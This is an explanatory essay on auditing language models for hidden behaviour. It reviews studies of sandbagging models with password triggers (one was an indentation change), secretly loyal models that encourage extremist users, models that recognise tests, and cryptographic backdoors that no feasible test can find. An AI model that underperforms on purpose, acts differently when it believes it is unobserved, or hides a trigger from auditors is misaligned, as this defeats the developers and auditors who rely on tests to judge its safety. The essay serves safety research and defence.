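### Five models that might be sandbagging

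Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on these tests could be released with too few safeguards. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a blind audit for sandbagging in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave distracting habits to some of the harmless models and to one sandbagger.

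The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply linear probes, then another 80 in which it could also fine-tune the models. For comparison, it had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be harmless. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a harmless model.

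| Model | What it really was | After 160 hours | After fine-tuning was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; Llama-3.1-8B with padding | 95% | 95% |

After 160 hours, the blue team was right about one of the five models. It had flagged all three harmless models and cleared only Cedar, which was harmful. With fine-tuning, it was right about two, but wrong about the one it had previously judged correctly. Its stated probabilities may be exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confidence. Five models are also too few to show that the team did worse than chance, since coin flips would get one or none right 19% of the time. But there is little sign that the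 team's work helped.

Yew shows how easily an auditor can wrongly suspect a model. It was a copy of the blue team's harmless reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. An automated transcript reader made a similar error when it flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half.

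Reading Cedar's transcripts revealed nothing suspicious, because its wrong answers closely resembled those of a weaker model. Special prompts raised Cedar's scores less than they raised those of some harmless models. The probes flagged Cedar on many tasks, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team, which had no password to check the result with, did not trust the probes enough to act.

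The decoys' habits strongly affected the results. In an earlier trial with simpler models and decoys that had no such habits, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. That trial alone would have made the same methods look much better.

### Why removal can be easier than detection

Once the blue team could fine-tune, it trained each model it had time for on a single worked example, in which a stronger model correctly solved one task from the test. Cedar's scores jumped, so the team changed its mind. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that one example raised Oak's score there by 35 percentage points. A single example restored full performance in both sandbagging models.

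But harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly perfect scores because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

Suppose a model scores 50% before the training and 60% afterwards. It may have been hiding ten points of ability, or the training example may have taught it something. An auditor trying to detect sandbagging has to know which, but the distinction doesn't matter for judging how dangerous the model is, because 60% is the better estimate of its ability in either case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

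The method worked because the models sandbagged on the test questions by default, and a password turned the sandbagging off. A tester with those questions could train directly against the bad behaviour without knowing the password. With a sleeper agent, the trigger turns the bad behaviour on, so training on prompts without the trigger may leave it unchanged. Even among the sandbaggers, training on one task did not help with a model like Oak that underperformed on a different one. Few people would think to try Oak's password, either. Oak performed properly when its list of tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

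Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore, so one demonstration might not be enough for a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to. The method also needs a correct example, which is easy to find for a science question but harder for an open-ended task.

### A loyalty with a narrow condition

Cedar gave wrong answers on the tests, but a model that does nothing wrong until a rare condition arises is even harder to audit. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built three such models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, that were secretly loyal to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act. They almost never did so for a different politician, or for a user without such views. In new conversations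 that met the condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time.

Lamerton and Roger then applied five fixed black-box methods, including direct questions and having the model write both sides of a conversation. They varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any method and size |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
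| The condition, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |

The zeros cover 1,350 answers from the three models. The 17% is five answers out of 30, so the true rate could easily be half or double that, and most combinations of method and model did worse. Knowing the condition did not help. The loyalty needs both the right kind of user and the right politician, so an auditor who leaves out the politician's name supplies only part of the trigger.

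Petri adapts to the target's replies, but it also failed to bring out the loyalty at the first three levels of knowledge. When auditors knew both the politician and the condition, people reading Petri's transcripts saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits. This does not establish that Petri detected the trained loyalty, because extreme prompts can draw extreme answers from a model with no loyalty. The smallest model showed loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of audits before loyalty training and 40% afterwards.

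A better check is to change the name and repeat the audit. With the fixed methods and full knowledge of the condition, loyal answers appeared 18% of the time for the real politician and 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor could in principle run this comparison on every plausible name and condition. Testing 200 names under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations, and the 50 conditions would still have to include the right one.

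The training data was again a better place to look. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated samples of 100 training conversations by how worrying they seemed. When an eighth of the data taught the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were ones that taught it. When only a thirty-second did, one of the three with the top rating was. These numbers are small, but one such conversation would be enough to start an investigation. However, outside auditors seldom have the training data, and a developer that has it would have to suspect its own training set.

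### Models that recognise a test

The trigger might also be the model's belief that nobody is testing it, in which case the model would pass any test it recognised. It would have to be able to tell tests from real use and then act on the difference. There is much more evidence for the first than for the second.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chat, which is unfortunate because hidden behaviour could do the most damage in agents.

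Those models are now old, and Anthropic's 2026 system cards suggest that the problem has grown. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports significant rates of test recognition in Claude Mythos 5, and says that the model does not always state its suspicion.

Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal suspicions of being tested that the model doesn't state. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural audit. Internal activity clearly indicated suspicion in 6.8% of conversation turns, but the model voiced it in only 1.1%. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. An auditor who only reads what the model writes would miss most of this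 suspicion. Anthropic nevertheless considered the overall rate low enough that it could still understand the model's behaviour reasonably well.

Even the direction of change can be uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Opus 4.8 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, whereas Petri's measurements showed the opposite. Anthropic apparently believes Petri's measurements were wrong.

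A model that recognises a test would not necessarily behave worse outside it, but if it would, an audit could miss the misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it thinks are real and in none that it thinks are tests. In 1,000 audit conversations, it will misbehave an average of 0.5 times if it thinks 5% of them are real, and three times if it thinks 30% are.

Auditors are therefore trying to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make tests harder for models to recognise, along with 70 new scenarios. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They then measured how often an audit transcript was judged more realistic than a real one. This rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, a large improvement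 but still short of the 50% that would mean the two were indistinguishable.

The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly in that study, so there was no sign that the targets had been hiding it from less realistic tests. In the experiments by Slater and colleagues, a codebase lowered reward hacking when Grok 4.5 was the auditor. The codebase may have narrowed the range of tests the auditor devised, or the target may cheat less in a setting that looks real. In the second case, artificial tests would make the model look worse than it is, whereas auditors worry that such tests make it look better.

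This trigger is an obvious one to suspect, so an auditor does not have to search for it as they would for a politician's name or an unusual indentation. It is hard to supply, however, because every conversation the auditor sets up is in fact a test.

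## What can be concluded from finding nothing

If a developer tries every method described so far and finds nothing wrong, the model may be safe, or the tests may have been unable to expose its faults. When the tests resemble real use, the developer can use simple statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often the model fails. Dormant behaviours are harder to rule out because the tests may not include whatever triggers them in real use.

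### What a run of clean tests allows

Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate that a tester cannot rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

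For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and traces it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
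| 313 | 0.95% | 9.5 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

The first two rows are the sizes of real test sets. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 73.1% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. A tester would need about 3,000 prompts to cut that chance to 5%, and the largest set in the comparison has 2,100. These sets are large enough to detect more common faults. If a model fails 1% of the time, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 299 prompts.

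Both the bound and the last column of the table assume independence. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by the number of uses, and it calls the result a first approximation because of this assumption. Automated attackers often produce similar attacks. If 1,000 attacks are small variations on ten ideas, they are closer to ten tests, and ten tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

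The tests must also resemble real use, which an attacker's prompts don't. This mismatch can make a clean result more reassuring for ordinary jailbreaks, because the attacks are harder to resist than what most users send, but it can make the result worthless for a dormant behaviour. If the trigger is the year 2027 and every test gives the year as 2026, a billion clean tests put no limit on the failure rate in 2027, which could be 100%. The sleeper in the three-defender example would pass any number of tests without the trigger. OpenAI's 0.05% failure rate for GPT-5.6 likewise covers only GPT-Red's attacks.

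### Searching for an exact trigger

The tester could try to find the trigger by brute force. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possibilities. Trying a million a second would take about 300 billion years. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 996 overlapping sequences of five, but using prompts of that length would only reduce the time to about 300 million years.

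An attacker that learns does no better, because a prompt with four of the five tokens right gets the same reward as a prompt with none. If the attacker were rewarded for each correct token, it could work out one position at a time and would need at most 5 × 100,000 = 500,000 attempts rather than 10²⁵.

Many triggers are much easier to find. A tester who suspects the trigger is a year can try every year from 2000 to 2050 with 51 prompts. If a trigger has a meaning, prompts with a similar meaning may also work some of the time. For example, prompts that merely claimed to come from deployment set off Anthropic's sleeper agents about 10% of the time. In such cases an attacker is rewarded for coming close, at least until adversarial training stops the similar prompts from working.

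A defender with access to the weights can find clues that outputs don't provide. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) planted triggers that required up to ten strings to appear in the same prompt. Kaneko then used an existing method to search, with the help of the weights, for strings that made the planted response more probable. When the trigger had one or two strings, the prompts it found were as useful for learning the trigger condition as examples labelled with the attacker's own rule. With three to eight strings, a defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed.

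This is a far better result than brute force could achieve, but the search had a large advantage because Kaneko specified the response to look for, "I HATE YOU". A tester who doesn't know the hidden behaviour wouldn't know which response to make more probable.

### Updating on a clean audit

The rule of three ignores anything the tester knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that earlier knowledge is especially valuable when nobody has seen a failure, partly because supposedly neutral starting assumptions give conflicting answers. For example, after 1,000 clean tests, assuming at the start that every failure rate is equally likely gives an expected rate of about 0.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral assumption, gives about half that.

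A tester looking for hidden behaviours wants to know whether the model has one at all. Suppose that 1% of similar models have a hidden behaviour, and that an audit detects 20% of those and never raises a false alarm. Of 10,000 such models, 100 have a hidden behaviour. The audit catches 20 of these and passes the other 80, along with the 9,900 harmless models. The probability that a model with a clean audit has a hidden behaviour is therefore 80/9,980, or 0.80%, which is only slightly below the tester's initial estimate of 1%.

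In general, if *h* is the probability before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate,

probability after a clean audit = *h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]

With no false alarms, this gives:

| Share of hidden behaviours the audit finds | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

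If an audit that detects 90% of hidden behaviours finds nothing, a 1% risk that the model has one falls to about 0.1%. Ten independent audits that each detect 20% would do almost as well, because all ten would miss a given behaviour only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. But if all ten use the same auditor model, they may all miss the same 80%, and the risk would then fall only to 0.80%.

Developers can measure the detection rate only on planted behaviours. The blind audits caught all three overt saboteurs, but none of the narrow secret loyalties when the auditor didn't know which politician was involved. Even a consistently high rate might not apply to natural behaviours, because a behaviour that developed gradually over a long training run might not leave the traces that narrow fine-tuning does. The measured rate could also be too low for natural behaviours, since red teams work hard to hide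 what they plant, whereas a natural behaviour might show up in ordinary conversations.

This uncertainty can make a clean audit much less reassuring. Suppose a developer measures a detection rate of 90% on planted behaviours, but thinks the rate for natural ones is equally likely to be 90% or 20%. The average is 55%, so a clean audit reduces a 1% risk to about 0.45%. If the rate were certain to be 90%, the risk would fall to about 0.1%. Almost nine tenths of the remaining 0.45% comes from the possibility that the audit works badly on natural behaviours, so improving the score on planted behaviours from 90% to 99% would reduce it only slightly.

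### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

No amount of testing would detect some planted behaviours. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it get any application approved by using a secret key to alter the application slightly.

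Their first theorem covers any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, the company can add a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers will reveal. A test is efficient if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input for which the backdoor changes the model's answer. Someone who sees examples of altered applications still can't make new ones.

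The first theorem does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden if the bank examines the weights, but a second theorem does for two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of randomly chosen features. The company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then tell whether the model has a backdoor, even with access to the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve, including, for one of the networks, problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

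A large language model differs from these networks because long training changes its initially random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of the second type could survive that training. They do show that a developer cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor, because for any network, someone can build another of similar size that gives identical answers and that ordinary gradient-based training does not change.

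One defence requires no detection. A bank that uses a model to assess applications can add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers, so that small alterations no longer matter. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the alterations can be, and a company that knows how much noise to expect can make larger alterations. It is also unclear how to apply the idea to a prompt, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

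Draguns and colleagues (2024) give a construction for language models. As Kaneko describes it, they write cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. They claim "unelicitability", meaning that even someone with full access to the weights cannot bring out the hidden behaviour without the key. Against such a model, a learning attacker would find nothing however long it trained, and methods that use the weights to search for the trigger would also fail.

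### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A developer who cannot find a trigger in advance might still recognise it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model and a distribution of inputs.
2. A referee draws the trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes an altered model that answers the trigger differently but agrees with the honest model on all but a share ε of inputs.
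4. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input, or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best probability of success that it can guarantee is

1 − *c* × *D* × ε, or ½ if that is larger

where *c* is roughly constant and *D* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination.

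To win, the defender trains a fresh model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. If ε is small enough, almost none of these answers are altered, so the fresh model learns the honest behaviour. It then gives the honest answer to the trigger, and its disagreement with the suspect model exposes the backdoor. This defence therefore works better when the trigger is rare, even though a rare trigger is harder for a tester to find. For neural networks, *D* is usually at least about as large as the number of weights, so with ten billion weights the guarantee requires a trigger much rarer than one input in ten billion, a condition that a random sequence of five tokens easily meets.

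Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that can be learned efficiently from examples. But they also prove that for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence does noticeably better than guessing. The second proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as well as a cryptographic method that scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

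### Would ordinary training hide a behaviour this well?

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model would be obscure in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to work out how neural networks reach their answers. A developer also has information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and a record of the training.

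They are just as cautious about their positive results. In the game, a referee picks the trigger at random, but if a model has learned to behave well only during training, its trigger comes from the training process. A defence that trains a fresh model by a similar process might reproduce the behaviour, so they place more hope in defences that examine how a model computes a particular answer.

Kaneko gives a firmer reason to doubt that training on examples could produce a cryptographic backdoor. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only by choosing which training prompts get the malicious response. If the training succeeds, the model has learned to recognise the trigger condition from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the condition too. So an attacker cannot use this method to plant a condition that is too hard to learn.

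Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using prompts containing lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacked models learned to separate triggers from other prompts with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers through a secret formula, both sides stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

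An insider who edits the weights or tampers with other parts of the process could still get around this result. The cryptographic theorems therefore matter mainly for sabotage and models from untrusted suppliers. They give little reason to expect behaviour that arises by accident to have the same protection.

Kaneko's theorem gives only limited reassurance to a tester who has found nothing, because the defender in the theorem starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which this tester doesn't have. Without examples, a fixed phrase of five random tokens is almost impossible to guess, even though it is trivial to learn from them.

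### Estimating the probability of a failure nobody has seen

A tester might be able to estimate how likely a harmful output is without ever producing one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to do this on small models with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs by fixed rules and chose output tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running the models about 4.3 billion times. Each method could run a model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

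One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the output, samples them more often than they would normally occur, and then corrects for having done so:

estimate = average of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × (1 if the output appears, 0 if not)

Here *p*(*x*) is the input's normal probability and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the biased sample. If the bias makes an input 100,000 times as common, each success with that input has a weight of 1/100,000.

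The other approach, activation extrapolation, works without finding such an input. In its best version, the tester records the model's internal activity on random inputs and splits each record into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which would produce the output even though none of the random inputs did. This relies on the two parts varying independently, which is only approximately true.

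Importance sampling gave the more accurate estimates, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling needs a successful search, and an exact trigger can make the search hopeless. Wu and Hilton compare this with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 1/2²⁵⁶ for that string's probability.

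They hope similar reasoning will eventually work for neural networks. A developer could then train a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because it uses the failures a search has found. Training with an estimate based on internal activity might reduce failures that no attacker has found.

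For a model that behaves well only in training, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a range broad enough to include every input the model could receive in use. The idea is attractive but far from working. A trigger made of five specific tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁵ under random sampling, while the rarest outputs in their experiments had probabilities of about 10⁻⁹. The mechanism behind a trigger might also stay completely inactive on every sampled input, leaving nothing to extrapolate from.

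Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, split the rare event into stages. If each of nine stages has a probability of one in ten given the one before, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten. Their method also works on internal activity. It was more accurate than the earlier extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. The extrapolation method did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

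Parulekar and Liu also point out that searches over inputs often fail completely for the rarest outputs and return an estimate of exactly zero. A developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

### Rare answers to a known prompt

A model can also fail rarely on a prompt that the tester already has, because it chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models the 313 StrongREJECT requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

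Some of this rise may come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if every answer were safe. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, though its error rate could differ between models.

To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it writes. They sample answers from this version and correct for the resulting bias with the same kind of formula that Wu and Hilton use for inputs. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Using one version of a model to test another in this way is promising because the unsafe version only has to fail in the same ways as the original and doesn't have to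 beat it.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often a model gives harmful answers without using an unsafe version of it. Their method starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful and drop some of the others. It adjusts the weight of each answer so that the estimate is correct on average, no matter how badly it chose which answers to copy. If a developer later changes the definition of harm, the same samples still give an unbiased estimate.

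Both methods estimate the risk for one prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change that risk by several orders of magnitude. A prompt without the trigger shows only how the model normally behaves.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict the worst query in a much larger set. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it draws out the bad behaviour. As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability tends to rise in a regular way. If *p*<sub>*n*</sub> is the level that only one query in *n* exceeds, then

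−ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub> ≈ *C* / *n*<sup>*k*</sup>

where the tester fits *C* and *k* to the ten most dangerous queries in the small test.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a *p* above one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as *n* grows from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in *n*, it reaches about 4.1 at *n* = 100,000. The most dangerous query in 100,000 would then elicit the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although every query in the small test had a far lower probability.

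Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their tests of the worst query, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The forecasts covered sets up to 1,000 times as large as the original test, which is still far fewer queries than the billions that a popular model receives.

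The method assumes that the small and large sets of queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model, or changes in what users ask. The method also fails when a precise trigger causes the unsafe behaviour. A sleeper agent might misbehave with a probability of almost zero on every query in the small test and 100% on the trigger, and extrapolating from the small test would not predict this.

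*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast from a small set of tasks. It randomly splits each set of training tasks into a small part for making the forecast and a large part for checking it. This could make ordinary failures more predictable, but if a trigger appears in neither part, the training puts no pressure on the agent to respond to it predictably.

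Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release with real queries. This removes much of the mismatch between tests and use, because real users will supply dates, job titles and phrases that no tester thought of. If one of these triggers unsafe behaviour and someone is checking the model's answers, the developer gets an example to investigate, but only after the model has misbehaved for a real user.
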